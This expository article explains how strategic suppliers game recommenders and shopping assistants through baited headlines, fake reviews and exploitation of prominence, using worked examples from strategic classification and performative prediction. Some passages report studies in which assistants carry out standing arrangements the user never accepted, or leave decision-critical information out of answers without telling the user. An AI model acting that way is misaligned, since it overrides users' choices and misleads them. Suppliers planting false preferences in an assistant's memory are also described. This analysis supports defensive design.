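# How strategic content suppliers undermine systems that learn what users want

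## The user, the learner and the supplier

Recommender systems, search engines and AI assistants choose things on a user's behalf, such as a video to play next, a page to read, a kettle to buy or software to run. They rarely make these things themselves. A video site depends on people who film videos, and a shopping assistant on merchants who write product descriptions. These choices therefore involve three parties. The user wants something, often without saying exactly what. The learner is the system that estimates what the user wants and chooses accordingly. The supplier makes the items or writes their descriptions, and gains when the learner chooses those items.

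Researchers have studied parts of this arrangement under several names, including strategic classification (in which the subjects of a decision rule change their own data to get a better decision) and models of clickbait. In each case, the learner cannot observe how much good an item does the user, so it relies on a proxy signal, such as a click, a rating or the text of a listing. Suppliers who work out what the proxy signal rewards will produce more of it, which may or may not benefit the user.

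### How a learner estimates preferences

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) describes three ways a learner can find out what users want. The learner can observe what users already do and generalise across those with similar histories, show them items whose appeal is uncertain and see how they respond, or ask them directly. Large recommenders rely mostly on observation, because nobody will answer questions about millions of items.

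YouTube has added signals over time to learn what viewers want. In 2011 its ranking relied heavily on clicks. A viewer looking for footage of that year's Wimbledon might click a promising thumbnail, find someone in a bedroom talking about the match, and then have the same experience with the next video. The company added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent, according to a 2021 YouTube blog post. But people also watch things they later regret, so the company began surveying them. Viewers rate some videos from one to five stars, and only time spent on four- and five-star videos counts as "valued watchtime". Most people skip the survey, so a machine learning model predicts their answers.

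An AI assistant gets much of its evidence in words. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, a help page current in late 2026, ChatGPT selects products using the request, the user's saved memories and custom instructions, and prices, descriptions and other material from third parties. For example, if a user once mentioned disliking clowns, ChatGPT may leave out clown costumes when they shop for a dog costume. Users don't have to ask ChatGPT to remember such preferences. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes a background process that reviews past conversations and records what it finds, including preferences the user only implied.

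Past actions can serve as evidence too. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) treats the user's preference as a hidden variable $p$ that the assistant estimates from earlier sessions $S$ and earlier tool calls $A$, written $\hat{p} = \psi(S, A)$. A user who books a cheap restaurant, visits a free attraction and rents a compact car has said nothing about flights, but probably wants economy class. Models often miss such preferences, even when no supplier is trying to distort the estimate. With the whole history available and no hints in the current conversation, GPT-5 scored about 53 out of 100 when the right value had recurred in the history, and about 21 when it had to infer the value from other kinds of choices.

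### Why suppliers adapt

Suppliers make money from being chosen. OpenAI tells merchants that its product results bring "higher-intent shoppers who are closer to making a decision". Boutilier and colleagues expect suppliers to reason strategically much more than users do, because suppliers compete for an audience or a market. A supplier also encounters the same ranking rule thousands of times, so it has many chances to learn by trial and error.

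This can happen even if the platform doesn't want it. YouTube conceded in 2012 that its earlier design had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, even when viewers then abandoned them. Newer designs can be exploited in a similar way. *IncVNM* (2026) presents a recommender that treats the order of a user's clicks as an order of preference, $C_1 \succeq C_2 \succeq \dots$, on the reasoning that people click first on whatever interests them most. If a merchant's picture attracts the first click, that user's record would rank the merchant's product above every product clicked later. With shopping assistants, suppliers can manipulate text as well as pictures. ChatGPT, for example, summarises product reviews from public websites, and OpenAI does not verify them.

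Users also adapt, for instance by refusing to click a post so that their feed won't fill with similar ones. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) analyses this as a separate game between user and platform. Recommenders may also change what people like, which *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) discusses. The concern here is suppliers who mislead a learner about tastes the user already has.

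### Why appeal does not reveal benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that the problem would remain even if a platform ignored revenue and cared only about its users' happiness. Their example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host cannot tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or is hoping that somebody will take them away.

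Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a deliberate one. An item appeals to the impulsive self with probability $p$, in which case the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. After each item, the deliberate self has had enough with probability $1-q$, and anything consumed after that point only wastes the user's time.

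Suppose each wanted item is worth 2 to the user, each item takes time worth 1 whether wanted or not, and $q = 0.8$, so that the user wants five items on average. Without any impulsive pull, the average session lasts five items and leaves the user 5 ahead. If $p$ rises to 0.8, the unwanted tail averages $p/(1-p) = 4$ items, so the session grows to nine items while the user's gain shrinks to 1. At $p = 0.9$, the tail averages nine items and the user loses 4 overall, so a user who foresees this stays away. Someone tracking session length would see what looked like steady improvement until the user suddenly left.

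Kleinberg and colleagues count the deliberate self's view as what the user really wants, a choice one could dispute. They also insist that appeal is often harmless, as when a host refills the salad bowl.

People seem to recognise the conflict between the news they say they want and the news they engage with. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to curate a feed for an invented person, they built one that was higher in quality than a feed designed to maximise engagement, and that they considered more satisfying. The researchers had screened out four people who showed no such gap, so the study helps explain how users understand the conflict but provides little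 evidence of how common it is.

The learner cannot judge an article's quality from its click rate alone. A good article and a bad one with a clever headline can both have a click rate of 60 per cent. Any rule that uses only the click rate must treat the two alike, even with more click data or computing power. To distinguish them, the learner needs other information, such as the post-click reward, which is the benefit observed after the user has chosen the item.

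### Two articles and one baited headline

A learner might choose which of two articles to show a reader with back pain. Reading the thorough guide is worth 8 points to her, and reading the thin list of tips is worth 2. The learner only has data on clicks. When the headlines are honest, readers like her click on the guide 40% of the time it is shown and on the tips 20% of the time, so the learner correctly shows her the guide.

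The supplier of the tips then writes a headline promising a cure that doctors have overlooked. The article itself does not change, but readers now open it 60 times in 100, so the learner switches from the guide to the tips. This is now the wrong choice, because a hundred showings of the tips produce 60 readings worth 120 points in all, while a hundred showings of the guide would have produced 40 readings worth 320.

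The learner also estimates what the reader prefers. Suppose it starts with even odds that she prefers thorough guides or quick tips. In its older data, from honest headlines, readers who prefer guides open a tips article 20 per cent of the time, and readers who prefer tips open one 60 per cent of the time. This reader prefers guides, but the new headline gets her to click on a tips article. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she prefers tips rises from 50 per cent to $0.6/(0.6+0.2) = 75$ per cent. A second click raises it to 90 per cent.

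If the bait pulls in both kinds of reader 60 per cent of the time, her clicks carry no information about which kind she is, and the correct probability is still 50 per cent. More data makes the error worse, because the learner multiplies the odds by 3 for each click and halves them for each showing without one. After ten showings with six clicks, the odds are about 46 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. Next month she looks for advice on a mortgage, where every headline is honest, and the learner shows her the quick tips. Taking down the baited headline does not repair the learner's wrong model of her.

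Two studies of assistant memory suggest that such errors last, although neither involved a supplier. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, examined 25 recommendation errors by the best-performing agent and traced 16 to outdated memories that it should have dropped, such as a preference for non-fiction in a reader who had moved to contemporary fiction. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) kept the question and the saved facts fixed and changed only what the assistant's memory held about the user, for example that they are "not good with numbers". Stored preferences of this kind led assistants to leave information critical to the user's decision out of later answers to unrelated questions, without telling the user.

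### Gaming, improvement and the game

Write $x$ for an item as it stands, $a$ for a change its supplier could make, $f$ for the learner's scoring rule and $u$ for the user's benefit. Gaming raises the score without raising the benefit:

$$f(x+a) > f(x), \qquad u(x+a) \le u(x).$$

Improvement raises both:

$$f(x+a) > f(x), \qquad u(x+a) > u(x).$$

The baited headline is gaming, but if the supplier had earned more clicks by adding tested exercises to the article, that would have been improvement.

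*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) shows that telling improvement from gaming requires knowledge of cause and effect. In one example, a software company screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Rewarding contributions produces better programmers if contributing improves their skills, but only more contributions if good programmers merely tend to contribute. The paper proves that designing a rule that induces improvement is as hard as discovering the causal structure behind the data.

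The same work gives a more hopeful example, in which a rule relies on a mere symptom of quality but still produces improvement. This happens when changing the symptom together with its cause costs less than changing the symptom alone. Star ratings, for instance, are a symptom of a kettle's quality. If faking them costs more than building a better kettle, ranking by stars will lead to better kettles.

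Cost enters through the best response, which is the action that gives a supplier the most, given the learner's rule and what other suppliers do. With $c(a)$ as the cost of a change, Miller and colleagues write it as

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; f(x+a) - c(a).$$

Suppose the top slot is worth 10 to whichever supplier holds it, bait costs 2, and bait lifts either article to 60 clicks in 100. If the guide's supplier doesn't use bait, the tips supplier earns 8 by baiting and nothing otherwise, so baiting is its best response. The guide's supplier then does best to bait as well. The two articles tie and split the slot, and each supplier earns $5 - 2 = 3$.

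Neither can gain by stopping alone, which makes this an equilibrium. With $\pi_i$ for supplier $i$'s payoff and $a_{-i}$ for everyone else's actions, the condition is

$$\pi_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge \pi_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every supplier } i \text{ and every alternative } a_i.$$

The thin article still gets half the showings, and the supplier of the good one now pays for clickbait just to compete.

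The learner can do better by moving first. In a leader-follower game one side commits to a rule and the others respond, so the leader picks its rule with their responses in mind:

$$f^* = \arg\max_f \; U(f, a^*(f)),$$

where $U$ is the total benefit to users. Suppose the learner commits to ranking by what readers say after reading. Bait then costs the tips supplier 2 and wins nothing, at least until someone sells fake reader ratings.

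Foresight can also help with suppliers who do not game. Boutilier and colleagues describe two creators and eight users, five closer in taste to one creator and three to the other. A creator who attracts fewer than four users quits. Matching every user to their favourite drives out the smaller creator and leaves three users badly served, whereas sending that creator one of the other five users, who is nearly indifferent between the two, keeps both creators. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds a related effect in a model of a firm that accepts applicants above a threshold. A firm that foresees gaming sets a higher threshold, and where real improvement is not too difficult, this strengthens every applicant's incentive to improve.

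Regret measures how a learner does over time. It is the gap between what the best fixed choice would have achieved over $T$ rounds and what the learner's actual choices $i_t$ achieved:

$$R_T = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(i) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(i_t).$$

Regret depends on whether it is measured in benefit or in clicks. If the learner shows the baited tips a hundred times while the guide's headline stays honest, regret in benefit is $320 - 120 = 200$ points. Regret in clicks is zero, because no fixed choice would have drawn more than 60. A learner can therefore have a strong guarantee for its proxy signal while the user gets less benefit in every round than another choice would have given.

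### When a defence scales

A defence may work today and fail once suppliers have better tools. For example, a supplier with a language model can reword a headline until it passes a filter that blocks known bait phrases. A defence scales if it continues to protect the user at least as well as suppliers become more skilled at gaming and can do it at lower cost, and as the assistant improves. Let $L(g,k)$ be the benefit a user loses to gaming with the defence in place, where $g$ is the suppliers' skill and $k$ is the assistant's capability. The defence scales if $L$ does not increase with either $g$ or $k$.

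The condition on $k$ matters because a better assistant may not protect its user better. In OpenAI's internal tests, ChatGPT's adherence to remembered preferences rose from 55.3 per cent in 2025 to 71.3 per cent in 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. Better adherence helps the user when the remembered preference is true, but it also makes the assistant follow a false preference more reliably when a supplier's bait has put one in memory.

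Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, found a version of this problem with no supplier present. In their tests, an assistant proposed a standing arrangement, such as declining all sales pitches, and the user either accepted or ignored it. When a matching case arose weeks later in the simulated history, assistants often carried out proposals the user had never accepted. In one setup, adding the text of the earlier proposals to the assistant's context raised the rate of this error from 26 to 53 per cent. Labelling the proposals to show whether the user had accepted them helped some models. With the labels, a Qwen model handled both the accepted and the ignored version correctly in 34 per cent of matched pairs, up from 9 per cent, while a Gemini model stayed near zero.

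## Gaming a published classifier and retraining on the result

A learner can be designed to offset gaming by requiring more than is needed. If the goal is to find kettle listings with 600 genuine reviews, and each seller is known to be able to afford another 500, the published requirement can be set at 1,100. Strategic classification is the theory of when this higher requirement protects the user and who bears the burden. Performative prediction covers the less far-sighted practice of publishing a rule, waiting for the data to change and retraining.

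### Jury and Contestant

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so a school might use it to choose pupils. Parents who find out can fill the attic with unread books.

The paper models this as a leader-follower game between a Jury (the learner) and a Contestant (the supplier). The Jury publishes a classifier $f$, which gives 1 for acceptance and $-1$ for rejection. A contestant with features $x$ then changes them to $\Delta(x)$, the features that give the highest score after subtracting the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected contestant moves if some accepted point costs less than 2 to reach, and otherwise stays put. The Jury wants to classify contestants correctly by their original features, so its payoff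 is the probability that $h(x) = f(\Delta(x))$, where $h$ is the true classifier.

The main result concerns separable costs, for which the cost of moving from $x$ to $y$ has the form

$$c(x,y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}.$$

In the simplest case, every state has a price and a contestant pays the difference to move between states. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and going back down is free. The cheapest accepted point to reach is therefore the one with the lowest $c_2$, whatever the starting point. The other accepted points don't affect who gets in, so the Jury can replace any classifier with a rule that accepts everything whose $c_2$ reaches some threshold $s$. The contestants who get in are those with $c_1(x) > s - 2$. The Jury chooses $s$ by trying the candidate values on a labelled sample and keeping the one with the fewest errors.

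With enough examples, this rule very probably comes within any chosen margin of the best accuracy possible against contestants who make their best response to the published classifier. It is quick to compute even when the true classifier is intractable to learn, because the contestants' movements blur the detail that makes the true classifier hard to learn.

Hardt and colleagues prove that for other costs, getting close to the best accuracy is NP-hard in general, even if the Jury knows every contestant's correct label and the costs behave like ordinary distances. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic because they require that, for any two sets of features, changing from one to the other is free in at least one direction. In practice, a hotel that advertises its pool and a hotel that advertises its breakfast would each have to do some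 work to imitate the other.

The method does work with costs that are only roughly right. Hardt and colleagues tested it on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using costs that reflected the revenue a spammer loses by making a message look innocent. Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of sending the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the cost model had sizeable errors.

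### Six hundred genuine reviews

Suppose a kettle is good for users if its listing has at least 600 genuine reviews. Acceptance is worth 1 to a seller, and fake reviews cost 2 per thousand, so a seller will buy up to 500 of them. If the learner publishes a cutoff of 600, every seller with more than 100 genuine reviews is accepted. If the published cutoff is 1,100, a seller with 600 genuine reviews breaks even by buying 500 fake ones, and anyone with fewer genuine reviews would lose money. The learner now accepts the right sellers, but if none has more than 1,000 genuine reviews, they have all bought fake ones to be accepted.

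With counts in thousands, $q$ for the cut the learner wants and $r$ for the price of a thousand fakes, the cut to publish is

$$t = q + \frac{1}{r}.$$

If the price of fake reviews halves to 1 per thousand, sellers can afford 1,000 of them, and the cutoff of 1,100 admits anyone with more than 100 genuine reviews. An unpadded cutoff would have given the same result at the old price. If genuine counts are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, the learner accepts 90 per cent of sellers, and more than half of those are bad.

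The learner can respond by publishing a threshold of 1,600 reviews if it has learned that the price has changed. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies learners that have to discover suppliers' responses as they go. The scale must also allow a higher threshold. Review counts have no upper limit, but a learner that ranks by stars can't set a threshold above five.

No single cutoff works when sellers pay different prices for fake reviews. Suppose half the sellers can now buy fakes for 1 per thousand while the rest still pay 2. A cutoff of 1,100 admits sellers in the first half almost regardless of how many genuine reviews they have. A cutoff of 1,600 sorts that half correctly but shuts out all the others, including those with 1,000 genuine reviews, who would have to spend 1.2 to gain 1.

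Hardt and colleagues argue against relying on a secret cutoff because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. Self-published romance authors, for instance, traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) adds that suppliers who don't know the current rule will still try to manipulate it. Secrecy also favours insiders, which matters if they sell bad kettles.

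### What good suppliers pay

The padded cut serves users at the expense of the good sellers. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this as the social burden, the average cost that a deserving applicant must bear to get in:

$$B_+(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{x':\, f(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\middle|\; y = 1\right],$$

where $y=1$ marks the deserving. With a published cut of 600, good kettle sellers pay nothing. With fakes at 2 per thousand and a cut of 1,100, they pay 0.6 on average, more than half of what acceptance is worth to them.

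Cheaper fake reviews increase the amount good sellers pay to be accepted. When the learner adjusts its cut $t$ perfectly to the price $r$, a good seller with $x$ thousand genuine reviews pays $r(t-x)$, which equals $1 - r(x - 0.6)$ as long as $x$ is below the cut. At a price of 1, the average good seller pays 0.8. As the price approaches zero, every good seller pays nearly the full value of acceptance, because having a few hundred more genuine reviews saves almost nothing when anyone can buy that many cheaply. So even where a moving cut protects users from cheaper gaming, good suppliers have less reason to take part as fakes get cheaper.

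Milli and colleagues prove a general version of the trade-off. They assume that a supplier needs more effort to improve its appearance by a larger amount, and none to look worse. Under these assumptions, if a rule is more accurate after gaming than the rule the learner would have used without gaming, it also imposes a higher burden. The most accurate rule imposes the highest burden of any rule worth considering. They recommend choosing a rule between these two, and raising the threshold gradually if suppliers need time to learn how to game it.

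The burden can also fall unevenly. If the same change is $\kappa$ times as burdensome for one group as for another, and the groups are otherwise alike, the gap between their burdens is $(\kappa - 1)$ times the second group's burden, so each rise in the threshold can widen it. The paper gives the example of a social media company looking for influencers, where rich users can buy followers and others have to attract them.

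One group can bear a greater burden than another even when raising a score is equally hard for both. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. When Milli and colleagues assumed that each extra point was equally hard to gain, raising the lender's threshold increased the extra burden on black borrowers. In a marketplace, a new seller with a good kettle but few reviews would be in a similar position.

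### Rewarding improvement

Hardt and colleagues judge accuracy by a supplier's original features, which amounts to treating every change as fake. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) criticises this assumption as often too restrictive, since the same effort can change both the features and the outcome. If sellers could only gain reviews by making better kettles, and each thousand reviews cost them 2, a published cut of 600 would be right. A seller with 300 reviews would improve its kettle until it reached 600, but would leave the kettle as it was if the cut were 1,100.

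Most suppliers can either game a scoring rule or make a real improvement. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when a scoring rule can get them to choose the real improvement. In their model, a supplier divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, and the learner observes only the resulting features. One of their examples is a restaurant that a review site ranks by its reviews and by how many people visit it.

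The numbers from their classroom example also work for the restaurant. Suppose an hour spent arranging fake reviews adds 3 points to the review score, an hour spent paying people to check in adds 3 points to the visitor score, and an hour spent improving the food adds 2 points to both. If the site ranks by reviews alone, the owner fakes reviews, because faking raises either score faster than improving the food does. But if the site ranks by the sum of the two scores, an hour on the food adds 4 points and an hour of faking adds only 3, so the owner improves the food.

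The test is how much faking it takes to replace an hour in the kitchen. Matching the 2 points on reviews takes two thirds of an hour, and matching the 2 points on visits takes another two thirds:

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{3} = \frac{4}{3} \ge 1.$$

Replacing an hour of cooking takes more than an hour, so some weighting will make cooking the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some rule that rewards higher scores can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too, and they give an efficient way to find the weights.

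Better tools for faking can push the total below 1. If software lets the owner fake 5 points an hour instead of 3, the owner can match an hour's cooking in $2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8$ hours and spend the other twelve minutes raising the scores further. No rule that rewards higher scores can then make cooking the better choice, whatever weights the site chooses. The break-even point in this example is 4 points an hour.

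The site could add a third score that better food also raises by 2 points, such as the number of returning customers. If the owner has to fake it separately at 5 points an hour, the total rises to 1.2 and cooking is again the better use of the owner's time. This defence can keep up with gaming as long as the learner finds new signals that good work improves together and that suppliers have to fake one at a time. It would stop working if a tool could fake several signals at once.

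Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the learner knows how each kind of effort affects each feature, and that the supplier understands the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to accept-or-reject decisions, to more general costs, and to suppliers who may not fully understand the rule or the causal links between features.

Whether scoring a symptom of quality, such as star ratings, improves quality itself also depends on the supplier's costs. In an example by Miller and colleagues, $X$ causes quality $Y$, which in turn produces a symptom $Z$, and the learner scores only $Z$. Suppose the supplier's cost of changing $X$ by $a$ and $Z$ by $b$ is $a^2 - ab + b^2/2$, so raising both together costs less than raising each separately. If the supplier changes only $Z$, it does best with $b=1$ and nets 0.5. If it changes both, it does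 best with $a=1$ and $b=2$ and nets 1. Quality then rises by one unit, even though the learner scores only $Z$. If the middle term were $+ab$, the supplier would do best by lowering $X$, and quality would fall.

The learner therefore needs to know the costs as well as the causes. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing a cost function that correctly tracks real improvement is also as hard as working out what causes what, so estimating the costs does not avoid the causal problem. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) shows that a learner that does know the causes can, by scoring causal features, remain accurate after suppliers adapt and align their incentives with its own. For a kettle, these features would include the heating element, which a shopping assistant usually knows about only from the seller's description.

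### Retraining instead of foresight

A learner may not know enough to work out suppliers' best responses in advance. The usual alternative is to retrain on recent data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a bank whose customers change their payment patterns once they know a model is scoring them. The correlations in the old data stop holding, so the bank fits a new model, and the customers respond to that one too.

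In the kettle market, retraining stops too early. Suppose the published cut is 600 reviews and fake reviews cost 2 per thousand. Sellers with between 100 and 600 genuine reviews all buy enough fakes to reach exactly 600. Once it is known which kettles were good, the learner's data show many bad kettles at 600 and only good ones above. The best rule for these data is a cut just above 600. Sellers then buy enough fakes to reach the new cut, and the learner raises it again.

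The crowd always consists of the sellers who started up to 500 reviews below the cut, so it contains more good sellers as the cut rises. At a cut of 850, it includes everyone who started with 350 to 850 reviews, and half of them are good. Rejecting the crowd would cause as many errors as accepting it, so the learner stops raising the cut. It then accepts 65 of every 100 sellers, including 25 bad ones. A cut of 1,100 would have produced no errors.

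At half the price, retraining raises the cutoff to 1,200, where the learner accepts 80 of every 100 sellers, including 40 bad ones. Rejecting every kettle would lead to no more mistakes than this, so retraining alone is not a defence that scales.

Any cut between 850 and 1,100 is an equilibrium at the original price. Milli and colleagues prove that equilibria form such an interval in their model, with the most accurate cut at the top. They regard the lower cuts as a possible advantage because they burden good suppliers less. The burden here is about 0.16 at 850, compared with 0.6 at 1,100, but this reduction matters less to a user who ends up with a bad kettle.

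### Stable points and optimal points

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey a framework that Perdomo and three colleagues introduced in 2020 for any predictor that changes what it predicts. Write $\theta$ for the model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear once the learner deploys it. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

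$$PR(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)).$$

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model only has to be the best fit to its own data:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_\theta \; \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})).$$

In the kettle market, 850 is stable and 1,100 is optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because a learner at a stable point sees no data that would challenge its model. The learner can check for stability by retraining and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is harder to check, because the data another model would produce don't exist until someone deploys it. An optimal point can also be hard to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a special case of this framework, so the NP-hardness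 result for general costs applies to the framework too.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which retraining settles down. It involves three quantities. The sensitivity $\epsilon$ limits how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves as the model changes, and $\beta$ limits how fast the loss's gradient changes with the data. If

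$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round shrinks the remaining distance by at least the factor $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$. In other words, when a change in the model shifts the data and the learner refits to the shifted data, the resulting change in the model must be smaller than the one that started it. The kettle market doesn't satisfy the theorem, because a tiny change in the cut can move a whole crowd of sellers and an accept-or-reject error has no smooth curve.

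*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that algorithms that minimise regret reach stability without the usual limits on how strongly the model affects the data. This helps engineers who want a system that settles, but it gives users no assurance about where the system settles. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), another survey, sorts the field's algorithms by whether they aim at stability or optimality. The loss function defines both goals, so neither protects users unless the loss measures their benefit, which a loss based on clicks or viewing time does not do.

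### The promoted video

A video site predicts how long people will watch each video and puts the videos with the longest predictions in the most prominent places. People then watch those videos for longer because they are prominent. Hardt (2026) uses this set-up in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* to study what retraining finds.

Let $v$ be the video's benefit to the viewer, measured as the hours of viewing it would earn on merit. Let $\theta$ be the predicted hours, and suppose each predicted hour adds $e$ hours of viewing through prominence. The observed average is then $v + e\theta$. With squared error as the loss, retraining sets the next prediction equal to that average:

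$$\theta_{t+1} = v + e\theta_t, \qquad \theta_{PS} = \frac{v}{1-e}.$$

The convergence condition becomes $|e| < 1$. If $v = 0.4$, $e = 0.5$ and the first prediction is zero, successive rounds give 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and the prediction settles at 0.8. People then watch for 0.8 hours on average, as the site predicts, but the viewer's benefit is still 0.4, half the prediction.

A site can easily make accurate predictions of this kind. Economists showed in the 1950s that a public forecast can come true despite its own influence, as long as the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. So when a site reports that its predictions match behaviour, it has shown only that it found a forecast that remains accurate after influencing what people do. Some of the extra viewing may benefit people, for example because they enjoy talking about a video that everyone else has seen. But the site would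 observe the same 0.8 hours from a video worth 0.4 with strong promotion as from a video worth 0.8 with no promotion.

If $e$ were the same for every video, all predictions would double and the ranking would still be right. But suppliers can influence $e$. A video that keeps people watching when they only arrived through autoplay gains more from a prominent place than a video that people have to seek out. A better video with $v=0.6$ and $e=0.1$ settles at a prediction of about 0.67, so the first video ranks above it even though both predictions are accurate. If the first video's supplier raises $e$ from 0.5 to 0.6, its prediction rises to 1.0. To get the same result honestly, the supplier would have had to raise the benefit by a quarter.

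Moving from the stable point to the optimal one wouldn't help the viewer. The two points coincide in the example so far, but they differ if promotion also makes viewing more uniform. Suppose the variance of viewing time is $0.3 - 0.2\theta$. At the stable prediction of 0.8, the expected squared error is 0.14. A prediction of 1.2 has an error of 0.30 on the existing data. Once the site deploys it, however, average viewing rises to 1.0 hours, the variance falls to 0.06, and the error drops to 0.10, which is the optimum. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error "steering", as opposed to "learning". The site has made its viewers more predictable, but the benefit to them is still 0.4.

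Stricter tests of accuracy don't close the gap either. A multicalibrated predictor is right on average within every group defined by the features and the predictions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can pass this test on the data it brings about and still have the highest possible performative risk. For example, if viewers finish a video with exactly the probability that the site predicts, predicting 50 per cent for everyone is perfectly calibrated but gives the largest squared error of any prediction. Predicting 0 or 100 per cent would also come true, with no error. All three predictions are calibrated, but viewers might have very different opinions of them.

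### Recovering the merit of a video

Hardt is more optimistic about retraining than this may suggest. He assumes that part of the outcome, which he calls the stable signal, doesn't depend on the model, and he shows that a learner can recover this signal even when the learner's own influence on the outcome is much stronger. In the video example, the stable signal is $v$.

One method is to add a penalty $\delta\theta^2$ to the loss, which holds predictions down. Retraining then settles at

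$$\theta_\delta = \frac{v}{1 + \delta - e}$$

whenever $|e| < 1 + \delta$. With $v = 0.4$ and $e = 1.5$, ordinary retraining runs away through 0.4, 1.0, 1.9 and 3.25. With $\delta = 1$ it converges to 0.8.

The penalty can also correct the ranking of the two videos. With $\delta = 1$, the worse video settles at 0.27 and the better one at 0.32. People watch both for twice as long as the site predicts, so the site is much less accurate than before, but it now recommends the better one. Any $\delta$ above 0.3 is enough. But if the supplier of the worse video raises $e$ to 1.2, $\delta$ has to exceed 2.4. A fixed penalty therefore stops working as suppliers get better at exploiting prominence.

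The other method needs only three successive predictions. In the first example, the site predicted 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.7. The second increase was half the first, so $e = 0.5$. Subtracting the effect of promotion leaves the viewer's true benefit, $v = 0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. The site can calculate this for each video separately, without waiting for retraining to converge.

This defence is attractive because it uses records the site already keeps. But it requires $v$ and $e$ to stay constant between rounds, and Hardt shows that the calculation fails when they vary. A supplier who knew about the defence could exploit this by using strong hooks at first and then toning them down. If $e$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 before the last round, the third prediction is 0.64 instead of 0.7. The site then infers that $e$ is 0.2 and that the video is worth 0.52, about 30 per cent more than its true value.

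Bait causes a more basic problem, because a misleading title can attract people wherever the video appears. If the title adds 0.3 hours of viewing at every level of prominence, the observed average is $0.4 + 0.3 + e\theta$, and the calculation gives the video's merit as 0.7. The bait's effect doesn't depend on the site's prediction, so retraining can't separate it from merit, and more rounds would still produce 0.7. The site would need evidence of the reward users get after clicking to find the 0.4.

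## Creators who produce for the recommender's estimate of the user

The video site in the previous section ranked existing videos. But creators, the suppliers of videos, music and articles, consider what a recommender rewards when deciding what to make next. This can leave users with worse content even if the recommender's estimate of their tastes is perfect and nobody writes a misleading headline. If the estimate is wrong, creators may make content that fits the error.

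### Competing for an audience

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, give an example with two creators and three users. The first creator can make item A or item B, and the second can only make C. The items would give users these benefits:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
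| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The recommender shows each user the best available item for them, and a creator earns 1 for each user it reaches. If the first creator makes B, only user 3 sees it, and the users get 2.6 in total. If the creator makes A instead, it wins user 2 by a margin of 0.1 and keeps user 3, who now gets 0.2 instead of 0.9 but has no better option. So the creator makes A, and the users' total falls to 2.0. This happens even though the recommender makes no mistakes, because a creator earns as much for a narrow win as for a wide one.

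Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz propose a rule based on the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint gain among those who contributed to it. For each user, the recommender draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 and picks at random among the items whose benefit reaches it. If none does, it shows nothing. Under this rule, the first creator can expect 1.6 showings from B and 0.7 from A, so it makes B. Users get a benefit of 2.145, still less than 2.6, because the recommender sometimes shows the worse item or nothing. In other examples, users can lose almost all of the possible benefit under either rule.

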